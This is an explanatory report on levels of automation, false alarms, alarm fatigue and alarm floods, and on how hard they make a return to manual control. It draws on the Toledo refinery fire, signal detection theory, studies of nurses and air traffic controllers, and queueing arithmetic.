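# Automation levels, alarm floods and the loss of the ability to return to manual control

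## Levels of automation, alarms and the return to manual control

Automation means that a device or system does all or part of a job that a person used to do. In most settings where a failure can kill people, it has not fully replaced the person. Refineries, airliners, ships, intensive-care wards and partly automated cars all keep someone nearby, and their designers rely on that person to take back control when the automation can no longer handle the situation. The "level of automation" describes how the work is divided between machine and person. Alarms alert the person to a problem. Taking back control is harder when a highly automated system also produces many alarms, because the person has little recent experience of running the system and must think through the distraction of the alarms.

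The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes an alarm flood during an accident at an oil refinery near Toledo, Ohio. On the morning of 20 September 2022, a leak forced an emergency shutdown of one unit, and the crude oil tower that fed it ran unsteadily for much of the day. Between 6:10 and 6:17 that evening, the console for this part of the plant received 55 alarms. One, colour-coded as high priority, indicated that liquid was rising in a drum meant for fuel gas. Seven minutes passed before an operator radioed the crew outside. "At this point, almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in," one operator recalled. Two workers outside, who were brothers, opened the drum to drain it. The liquid was naphtha, which is highly flammable. Its vapour caught fire at 6:46, killing them both.

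### Three ways to describe how much the machine does

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, is the usual reference for a ten-level scale that runs from a person working unaided to a computer that ignores the person. The scale has been reworded several times. The table paraphrases the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) and adds a column on what the person still has to do.

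| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoing in time |
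| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reacting afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Knowing to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and itself decides whether to inform the person | Reacting if informed |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than the even numbering suggests. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the operator acts, but from level 6 on, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it, so a distracted operator's inaction counts as approval. The National Research Council warned against treating the numbers as measurements, because they give only a rough order and the distance between levels is not fixed.

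The paper also notes that at levels 2 to 4, an air traffic controller who likes the computer's suggestion can still carry it out manually, by speaking the instruction to the pilot, or send it over a data link with a single keystroke. At higher levels, the manual option is gone. A designer who picks level 7 and still wants people to be able to take over therefore has to provide a separate manual route and keep it working, even though nobody uses it from day to day.

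A single number for a whole system also hides a good deal. A radar display may gather and process data with no human help and leave every decision to the controller. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the work into four functions:

- acquiring information, as when a radar picks up two aircraft;
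- analysing it, as when a computer works out how soon they will meet;
- selecting a decision, such as which aircraft should turn;
- implementing the action, which here means sending the instruction.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Under their four-function model, the Toledo operator's remark that "almost everything's in manual" applied to deciding and acting. The sensing and alarm logic stayed fully automatic and kept producing alarms as fast as the plant's condition triggered them. A return to manual control is usually partial in this way. The operator takes over the decisions but still depends on automated instruments to know what is going on.

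The model is also relevant to choosing the level of automation. The National Research Council argued that decisions with uncertain or risky results should stay at the lower levels. Passing an aircraft from one controller to the next has a predictable outcome, so a computer can safely do it. The outcome of an instruction to a pilot is less predictable because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply.

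Road vehicles have their own scale, SAE J3016, published by the engineering society SAE International, with levels from 0 to 5. The levels differ largely in who is the fallback, meaning who must respond when the automation fails or reaches the edge of the conditions it was built for. The ten-level scale does not cover this.

- At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and is the fallback at every moment, with or without a warning.
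- At level 3 the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may stop watching the road but must stay ready to drive when the car issues a request to intervene.
- At level 4 the car is its own fallback. If nobody responds, it brings itself to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, for example a stop at the roadside.

Level 5 is like level 4 but without the set conditions. The burden on the human does not shrink steadily as the level rises. A level 3 user does less than a level 2 driver for most of the trip, but may have to switch from reading a message to controlling a moving car. Returning to manual control is arguably hardest at level 3, which is also the highest level that relies on a person as the fallback.

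### What counts as an alarm

An alarm is a signal that something is wrong and that the operator needs to act, such as the high-level alarm on the Toledo drum. The definition includes the need for action because modern control systems can attach a signal to almost anything. According to industry guidance cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, if the operator would only pass the information on to someone else, the signal could go to a different system instead.

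A false alarm occurs when the condition it is meant to detect is absent, as when shower steam sets off a smoke detector. A nuisance alarm is correct but calls for no action, such as a low-flow alarm from a pump that the crew has just switched off on purpose. Engineers can reduce false alarms with better sensors or thresholds, but for the pump they need alarm logic that accounts for whether it is supposed to be running. The difference may not matter much to an operator with forty other alarms on the screen, who has to read each one before dismissing it.

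These definitions leave out two problems that occurred at Toledo. The most frequent alarm in the last hour and a quarter reported high flow from a neighbouring gas plant into the drum, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in a minute. It correctly indicated where the liquid was coming from, so it was neither false nor a nuisance, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Instruments can also make conditions look safer than they are. When the crew outside opened a small valve at one of the drum's level gauges, the reading fell to zero, which suggested that the drum was emptying when it was still full.

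### Floods and fatigue

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, usually defined as more than ten in ten minutes. The Toledo console recorded 3,712 alarms in about twelve hours. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond to alarms more slowly, less often or less carefully after long exposure to alarms that need no action. For example, a nurse whose patient monitors sound all day for trivial reasons starts to finish the current task before looking up.

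Alarm floods and alarm fatigue develop over very different timescales, though people often confuse them, partly because both end in a missed alarm. A flood builds within minutes and overwhelms an alert, conscientious operator as surely as a bored one, because reading speed and working memory are limited. Fatigue builds over weeks or years. It changes what the operator expects an alarm to mean, and that expectation persists into later shifts, including quiet ones.

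The refinery's records suggest that the flood hit people who were used to few alarms, and there is little evidence that years of pointless alarms had worn them down. In January 2022 the same console averaged about five alarms an hour, well within the company's target. It averaged about nine an hour on the day before the accident and 254.5 on the day itself. However, alarms had been more frequent in July, when the plant restarted after maintenance, and an hourly average cannot show how many of the alarms deserved attention.

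Alarms can desensitise operators even when their average rate is just below the usual threshold for a flood. Before a fatal collision on the Washington Metro in 2009, the train control system was producing roughly 8,000 track-circuit alerts a week, an average of about eight every ten minutes. Federal investigators concluded that so many alerts would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers.

### Taking control back, or stopping

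Reversion is a move from a higher level of automation to a lower one, sometimes all the way to full manual control. A pilot who switches off the autopilot and flies by hand has reverted. Handover is the transfer of control from machine to person, as when a driver takes the wheel after a level 3 car issues a request to intervene.

In that example the machine starts the handover by sounding a warning when it detects that it has reached its limit. The person, who may have been busy with something else, has to respond before time runs out. The warning is itself an alarm, so the person may miss it among other alarms or doubt it because earlier ones were false. Sometimes there is hardly any warning, as when an autopilot disconnects because its sensors disagree and the crew must take control at the same moment they learn of the problem.

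The person can also start the handover, as when a driver sees the car drifting towards the kerb and grabs the wheel. This requires the person to notice, unprompted, that the automation is making a mistake. Level 2 driving depends on this ability, but people are bad at it. The National Research Council listed detecting unexpected, infrequent events first among air traffic controllers' weak points, and it regarded those weaknesses as typical of skilled operators in other fields.

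Regulators have long treated the ability to take over from automation as something designers must protect. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard, systems "shall" not depend so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has eroded, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or run the system by hand. The standard is weaker on manual overrides, which automation "should" allow unless the user would not have enough time to decide. This exception is significant because many takeovers fail for lack of time.

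After a failure, a person can take manual control, or the machine can enter a safe state, a condition it can reach without human help, such as a stopped vehicle or a shut-down plant. Manual control keeps the process going, but the person needs up-to-date knowledge, practice, working controls and enough time. A safe state removes most of the need for control, but a plant loses production and a car may stop in an unsuitable place.

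The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the operators at Toledo would probably have done better to shut the crude tower down or put it into circulation, a holding mode for the unit. It concluded that either step would likely have let them cope with the alarms and work out which valve to close. But someone would have had to give the order, and the refinery had no guidance on which abnormal conditions should trigger it.

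Stopping is not always a safe fallback. An airliner at cruising altitude cannot pull over like a car, and a state that is safe for one part of a plant can disturb the rest. The emergency shutdown that morning left a storage line as the only outlet for the crude tower's naphtha. The line could not always take the full flow, and the tower exceeded its pressure limit eleven times during the rest of the day shift.

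### How the failures connect

These failures tend to follow a certain order. When most alarms require no action, operators learn to doubt them and respond slowly to the one that matters. By then the upset has spread and set off further alarms, faster than anyone can read them. The operator has been watching instead of controlling, and may not know the current state of the system or, after months of automatic running, quite how to handle it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. The operator then needs to take manual control, but the manual mode may be blocked, missing or too slow for the load. An accident can happen without all of these failures. At Toledo, there is little sign that operators doubted the alarms,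 and the manual controls worked. But the regularly scheduled operator had been running the console alone for less than a month, and the refinery had no simulator on which to practise an upset of the crude tower. At 5:41 an operator opened a valve to relieve one overfull drum. The naphtha flowed through that valve into the gas plant and then into the fuel gas drum during a flood of alarms, and the valve stayed open until 7:04, eighteen minutes after the fire began.

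## Why most alarms are false, and how operators learn to respond

In many control rooms and hospital wards, most alarms need no action, so operators who doubt an alarm are often right. This can happen even with good sensors and careful designers. One reason is where designers set the alarm thresholds. The other is that serious faults are rare, so a detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one. Operators' reactions are harder to predict. Many respond late or stop responding, but some start checking everything themselves, and others switch the system off.

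### Where designers set the threshold

An alarm turns a measurement into a yes or a no. A smoke detector measures particles in the air and sounds when the reading passes a threshold. Burnt toast also produces particles, so its readings overlap with those from fires. If the threshold is low, the detector catches nearly every fire but also sounds often for burnt toast. Raising the threshold enough to prevent these false alarms makes the detector miss some small fires.

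Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of this problem, distinguishes four outcomes: the hit (an alarm during a real fault), the miss (no alarm during a real fault), the false alarm (an alarm with no fault) and the correct rejection (no alarm and no fault). It also distinguishes a detector's threshold from its sensitivity, which is how well it tells faults from normal conditions. A better sensor or algorithm raises sensitivity and can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

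The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose that readings in normal conditions and readings during a fault both follow bell curves of the same width. Then d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and it follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A detector that does no better than chance has a d′ of 0. One that catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks when nothing is wrong has a d′ of about 4.7, which is very good.

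Wickens and Colcombe (2007) point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers usually set the threshold low because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. The assumption is hard to fault for any single alarm, since an unnecessary look at a gauge takes a few seconds and a missed fire can kill people. Repetition causes the trouble, because the same operator answers thousands of these alarms and remembers how they turned out.

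Early warning also produces false alarms, because the further ahead a system predicts, the less certain the prediction is. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes two tools that US air traffic controllers have had. Conflict Alert predicts that two aircraft will come too close within the next two or three minutes. Conflict Probe looks up to 20 minutes ahead, and controllers generally thought it gave an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts. A person who has to take over from automation needs as much notice as possible, but more notice tends to mean more false alarms.

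### Why rare faults make most alarms false

The positive predictive value of an alarm is the share of alarms that report a real fault. It depends on how common the fault is as well as on the detector. Let p be the probability that a fault is present at any one check, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then:

positive predictive value = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

The top of the fraction is the rate of true alarms, and the bottom is the rate of all alarms. Take the very good detector above, with h = 0.99 and f = 0.01, and a fault that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. Over 100,000 checks, the expected results are:

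| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so about 91% are false. People easily confuse this figure with the detector's false-alarm rate, which is the 1% of normal checks that set off an alarm.

Catching the one missed fault would still leave only about 9% of alarms real (100 out of 1,099). Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more. For 70% of alarms to be real, there could be only about 42 false alarms alongside the 99 true ones, which would mean cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.04%.

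A designer could reach 70% with the same sensor by raising the threshold, but under the bell-curve assumption the detector would then miss about ten faults in every hundred instead of one. Keeping the 99% hit rate would take a better sensor, with a d′ of about 5.7. Designers who face this choice understandably leave the threshold low and accept the false alarms.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard recommends telling users that false alarms are inevitable when the event an alarm is meant to detect is rare. This is honest, and it may stop people from concluding that the equipment is broken. It also gives them good reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

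### The "cry wolf" effect

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to respond less to alarms after repeated false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton's *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995) describes one form of it, in which people tend to respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true. If 9% are real, an operator who does this answers roughly one alarm in eleven. Unless something else distinguishes the real alarms, the operator also ignores about ten in eleven of those.

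Probability matching is a poor strategy. When 9% of alarms are real, finding one real fault takes about eleven checks. The operator should check every alarm if missing a fault does more harm than losing the time for eleven checks, and otherwise none. In safety-critical work, missing a fault nearly always does more harm. But the operator notices checks taking time from other work many times a shift, while the harm from a missed fault may never occur.

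Experienced operators are often more selective and learn which types of alarm they can ignore. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) describe security analysts who disregard whole classes of alert that harmless local activity explains. They cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them and judged 83% to be false. They also present an illustrative scenario in which a submarine sailor monitors a cybersecurity display. Some of its alerts are present from installation and never clear, whatever the sailor does.

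Ignoring alarms by type is more sensible than ignoring them at random, and it usually works. It fails when a real fault triggers a type of alarm that the operator has learned to dismiss. According to the FAA standard, users find it harder to regain trust in automation after a failure than to develop it in the first place, so operators may keep dismissing an alarm even after the plant fixes the bad sensor that caused it.

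### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An operator also draws conclusions from an alarm that stays silent. In papers from 2001 and 2004, Meyer distinguished two kinds of dependence on an alarm system: compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is not checking while it is silent.

If operators were strictly rational, their compliance would depend on the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct, and their reliance would depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are correct. In the worked example these are 9% and about 99.999%, so operators would be sceptical of every alarm and quite relaxed between alarms. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

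Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and it took some mental arithmetic to tell whether the gauge had left its safe range. A fault occurred in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no help, and the other three had an automated aid that gave an alert in a synthesized voice when it detected a fault. The students with imperfect aids knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

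| Aid | Aid's errors in 80 trials | Average time to report a fault | Accuracy in detecting faults (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | None | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, but the one that gave false alarms did more harm than the one that missed faults. Students using the false-alarm aid took more than twice as long to report a fault as students with no aid, and they were less accurate. The performance of students using the aid that missed faults was not significantly different from that of students with no aid.

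The results for compliance matched the theory. After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were not ignoring them. They were probably slower because they checked the gauge before answering, which is reasonable when nearly half of the alarms are false.

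False alarms appeared to reduce reliance, contrary to the theory. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a fault, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick error in the seconds before any fault or alarm, when only the joystick task needed attention. The average error was 243 for the group with false alarms, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect aid or no aid, so the students with false alarms were apparently still watching the gauge. The group with misses averaged 182, which was not reliably different from 243.

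One possible explanation is that the extra alarms were disruptive simply because they interrupted the students. People can also spot a false alarm at once but may never learn of a miss, so the students may have decided that the aid was generally bad, without judging its false alarms and misses separately. Or they may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, although their slow responses suggest that this did not help much. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights and also found that frequent false alarms drew attention towards the raw instrument readings and away from other tasks, though the experiment had little statistical power.

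Wickens and Colcombe got a different result with student pilots, who did a similar joystick task while an alert helped them watch for aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms per condition. In the second, the basic version of the alert made four misses and sixteen false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they did better on the joystick task and detected conflicts more accurately. This is roughly what Meyer's distinction predicts, because an alert that seldom misses lets people leave the traffic display alone and concentrate on flying.

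The two sets of results may be compatible. In the second cockpit experiment, 42 of 58 basic alerts (72%) were real. For the students with the false-alarm-prone gauge aid, 40 of 72 (56%) were real. The pilots were also told to give slightly more emphasis to the joystick task, while the students were told to treat both tasks equally. A low threshold may therefore help as long as most alarms are still real. But both laboratories made conflicts or faults about as common as normal events, which almost never happens outside a laboratory. Even the students' 56%, which caused so much trouble, is far higher than the 9% in the worked example.

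### When an aid is worse than none

If an unreliable aid can leave people worse off than no aid, there should be a level of reliability at which it starts to help. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled sixteen studies and put this level at about 70% correct. Rein and colleagues later used more formal statistics on twelve studies and estimated it at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The gauge experiment is consistent with either figure, because its false-alarm-prone aid was right 60% of the time and made people perform worse.

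The 70% figure is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, counting silences as well as alarms, not the share of alarms that are real. The detector in the worked example is right 99% of the time, so it passes easily, even though 91% of its alarms are false. A detector that never sounded would also pass, because it would be right 99.9% of the time.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to apply their threshold to Conflict Probe. The tool scored above the confidence interval when they counted a large set of correct silences and below it when they counted none. They also looked for a threshold based on positive predictive value, which would be more useful to a designer, but they found no reliable relationship between that measure and performance in the studies. The 70% figure is probably best taken as a warning that a sufficiently bad aid does harm, not as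 a pass mark for real alarm systems.

The estimate also leaves out the common situation in which operators cannot see all the raw data, because Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could. Someone with a readable gauge can do without a poor alarm, but an operator who has no other way to detect a leak may be better off with a poor alarm than with none, and has to tolerate its false alarms.

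Wickens and Colcombe note that people may continue to depend on an unreliable aid when they would do better to ignore it. Distrust is the more familiar problem with frequent false alarms, but some of the harm comes from people who still follow the aid. In the gauge experiment, students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with about a third of its false alarms.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best-known example of alarm fatigue. According to the review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020), 85% to 99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant. Such figures combine false alarms, such as those from a slipped sensor, with nuisance alarms. A nurse on duty responds to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient, which takes up 35% of their working time.

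*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) covers 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit from pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen and pulse rate through the skin. Of these alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, and many lasted only two seconds. A threshold can turn small fluctuations into many alarms. Only 2% of the pulse-rate readings were outside the limits, but they set off 18,218 alarms, with a median duration of 18 seconds.

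The researchers took the short durations as a sign that many of the alarms were unwarranted. This is plausible, but a short alarm can also be real, since a baby's oxygen level can fall and then recover. The distinction may not matter to the nurse. If finishing a task and reaching the cot takes longer than 30 seconds, most alarms will have stopped by then, and the nurse learns that waiting usually works.

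The Kenyan data cover the number of alarms, not nurses' responses. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) studied nurses' response times, and Conklin and colleagues cite that study as evidence that the "cry wolf" effect measurably slows responses to true events. But workload could also explain slower responses after many alarms, because shifts with many alarms are often busy, and busy nurses respond more slowly even when they trust the monitors completely.

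Teaching nurses to handle alarms better seems to help somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) compares responses in intensive care before and after nurses received a manual. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs, and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. More than half were still ineffective, including delayed responses, ignored alarms, and alarms that nurses silenced or deactivated without investigating. Some of those responses may have been harmless, since many alarms mean nothing, but nurses can't tell which alarms matter if they silence them without looking.

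### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

False alarms do not always seem to make operators disregard true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were not more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late, and those facilities did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close.

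In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched automation data to voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts. En-route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, did not respond to 62% of their alerts. That figure does not by itself show severe alarm fatigue, because none of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, and when controllers did act, 67% of their responses came before the alert. Many alerts were also so short that either the controller had already solved the problem or it had resolved itself.

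Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that between 81% and 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances or unnecessary. Their estimate is much higher than the 47% in the later study, mainly because it includes alerts that were valid under the software's rules but gave no useful information to the controller, who had often seen the conflict already.

That is probably the main difference from the gauge experiment. Looking for conflicts is the core of a controller's job, and the alert is a backup. The students had a gauge that was tiring to read and an aid that could read it for them, so they had more to lose when the aid was wrong. Controllers can also often see why an alert sounded. The software may predict a conflict between a climbing aircraft and one above it, while the controller knows that the climbing pilot has agreed to level off. A false alarm may damage trust less when the reason for it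 is obvious.

The method could also have hidden an effect. It compared only five facilities, which differed in much besides their false-alert rates. If controllers at all five had become equally wary of alerts, the comparison would not show it. Response times are also a poor measure of how much controllers trust an alert when they usually act before it sounds.

Trust in the alerting system matters most when the controller has not noticed the conflict. Such cases are rare, so a few hundred alerts cannot show how controllers respond to them. The FAA had requested the 2007 research after several incidents in which controllers appeared not to have responded properly to alerts, and Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that a high rate of nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers.

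False alerts can be much more common than at these facilities. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an eleven-month period in the upper airspace of part of West Africa and judged 313 of them to be false. There was only about one alert a day, so the volume was no burden, but less than 1% of the alerts were real. The paper's wider concern is that controllers could also begin to disregard other alarms with the same sound, including ones that work well.

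### When false alarms lead people to switch off

The FAA standard lists mistrusting alarms, ignoring them and turning them off among the usual reactions when few of them are true. Someone who switches off the automation itself returns to manual control, but someone who silences only the alarm leaves the automation running and loses the prompt to take over. People who tire of approving an AI agent's actions can end up in the same position if they turn the approvals off.

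Early hybrid closed-loop insulin pumps are an example of the second case. They read a glucose sensor under the skin and adjust the background supply of insulin automatically, while the user still enters meals. Users of the early models had to calibrate the sensor with finger-prick tests, respond to alarms, and deal with the pump dropping out of automatic mode when the sensor data looked doubtful. Some users gave up on automatic mode and went back to setting the pump themselves. False alarms were only part of the burden, since calibration and sensor trouble are good reasons to leave automatic mode even when every alarm is correct.

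These users could realistically switch to manual mode, which was on the same device and familiar to people who had managed their diabetes for years. They also put up with the annoyance themselves and had the authority to end it. A refinery operator has none of these advantages. One person cannot run a large unit without its automatic controls for long, and company rules may forbid trying. A distrustful operator is therefore more likely to respond slowly than to switch to manual.

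The effect of false alarms also depends on what the person is supposed to do in response. False alarms that call for the person to take over tend to discourage them from doing so. A driver who has received several needless requests to intervene, each of which ended well without any action, has some reason to wait a moment longer at the next one. Other alarms call for the person to do something to keep the automation running, such as another calibration. These tend to push people towards manual control, because the easiest way to stop them is to leave automatic mode.

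False alarms can also lead a person to monitor more closely yet respond more slowly to real faults. The students whose aid was prone to false alarms seem to have watched the gauge even when the aid was silent. They were still the slowest group to respond to a real fault, and the extra monitoring made them less accurate with the joystick.

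## Alarm floods: when alarms arrive faster than they can be handled

Better sensors can reduce false alarms but do little to prevent floods, because many alarms in a flood indicate real conditions, such as a stopped pump or low pressure.

### The limits and what they rest on

Control rooms usually judge their alarm rates against three documents: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. *Alarm Management* (2021), a training presentation by the engineering company ABB, points out that a plant can comply with the IEC standard but cannot claim to comply with EEMUA 191, which contains no mandatory requirements.

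The numbers in all three are similar. The table follows the summary in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191 (2013). The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has since replaced the third and includes a section on avoiding floods.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
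|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, plant steady | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, which have stayed on for a day or so | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

A flood starts when the rate reaches ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when it drops below five. If both thresholds were ten, a rate that hovered around ten would count as a series of short floods, even though the operator would have had no real chance to recover between them.

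The target for the average alarm rate is based on an estimate of how long one alarm takes to handle. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover. On that estimate, one alarm every ten minutes fully occupies one person. This rule of thumb may be a little strict, since an operator can often start on a second alarm while waiting for the first reading to respond. The Centre adds that the benchmarks suit large process plants with central control rooms, and that other industries need to adjust them.

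The origin of the flood threshold is less clear. At ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator has one minute for each, which is enough to read it and make one simple response but usually not enough to see whether the response worked. The threshold therefore seems to mark the point where operators stop handling alarms properly and start triaging them.

Real plants have often far exceeded these limits. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peaks ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. These figures are old, but the gap was so wide that a plant could have improved a great deal since then and still exceed the limits.

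An acceptable average alarm rate also doesn't rule out floods. A plant could have all 144 of its daily alarms within ten minutes and none for the rest of the day, and still meet the target exactly. Even the limit of 1% of the time in flood allows about seven hours of flooding a month, and they are likely to come when the plant is in trouble.

### How one fault becomes a flood

Suppose that a pump supplying cooling water to part of a chemical plant fails. The alarms might build up like this:

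1. The pump trips, meaning that its automatic protection shuts it down. The control system reports an overloaded motor, a stopped pump, low water pressure and low flow, so one event has already produced four alarms.
2. The equipment that needs the water begins to overheat. Six heat exchangers pass their temperature limits one after another. A compressor does the same, and its own protection trips it, which sets off another group of alarms in whatever the compressor was feeding.
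3. Duplicates follow. Many measurements have both a "high" and a "high-high" limit, and important ones have two or three sensors, so a single rise in temperature can sound an alarm several times.
4. Some readings settle close to a limit and keep crossing it. Each crossing sounds the alarm again, and engineers call this a chattering alarm.
5. The newest alarms push the oldest off the screen. If the list shows 30 lines and alarms arrive at 25 a minute, the first report of the failed pump disappears after 72 seconds.

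The operator then sees a screen full of alarms about consequences. Each is accurate, but dealing with them one at a time will not restart the pump. The IChemE Safety Centre lists showing causes and effects with similar priority among the common results of having no clear alarm policy. The screen then does not distinguish the failed pump from the compressor that stopped because of it. Some systems mark the "first-up" alarm, the earliest in a related group, to preserve this distinction.

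An alarm chatters when noise moves a reading back and forth across the alarm's threshold. For example, an alarm might sound at 80°C and clear as soon as the reading falls below 80°C. If the temperature is exactly 80°C and electrical noise moves the reading by half a degree either way, the alarm will sound again and again. Engineers can prevent this by adding a deadband, so that the alarm sounds at 80°C but clears only at 78°C. Without one, a single instrument can produce as many alarms as an operator is meant to handle. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where one alarm sounded 921 times in seven days, or about once every eleven minutes. Nine alarms produced 85% of all the alarm activity there.

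Older control rooms had some protection against floods because alarms were expensive. According to ABB, until the 1970s each alarm took up space on a physical panel and required engineering time, so someone had to justify it. The panel also showed everything at once, and operators could recognise a fault from the pattern of lights. An engineer can add an alarm to a modern system with a few clicks, at almost no cost, and the operator sees only a small part of the plant at a time. Automatic protection adds to the problem because it can shut down several machines before the operator has finished reading about the first.

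### What one operator can keep up with

The arithmetic is the same as for a queue at a shop counter. Let λ be the number of alarms arriving per minute and s the number of minutes the operator spends on each. The load on the operator is:

load = λ × s

A load of 0.5 takes up half the operator's time. At 1, the operator has no time for anything else. Above 1, alarms arrive faster than the operator can clear them, and the backlog after t minutes is:

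backlog = (λ − 1/s) × t

Here 1/s is the number of alarms the operator can clear in a minute. The table assumes that alarms arrive evenly and that each takes 30 seconds to clear, which is optimistic if the operator has to do more than read the message and glance at the relevant display. The third row uses the seven minutes at the Toledo refinery when the console received 55 alarms, and the last uses the eleven minutes before an explosion at Milford Haven in Wales in 1994.

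| Alarms | Load | Backlog at the end | Time to clear it if no more arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10 minutes (the flood threshold) | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 20 in 10 minutes | 1.0 | 0 | None |
| 55 in 7 minutes (Toledo) | 3.9 | 41 | About 21 minutes |
| 275 in 11 minutes (Milford Haven) | 12.5 | 253 | Just over 2 hours |

Delays start well before the load reaches 1, because real alarms come in bunches. The standard queueing model assumes that alarms arrive at random and that some take much longer to handle than others. In this model, the average wait for an alarm to get the operator's attention is s × load / (1 − load), where s is the average handling time. If s is 30 seconds, the wait is 30 seconds at a load of 0.5 but four and a half minutes at a load of 0.9, when the operator may still seem to be coping.

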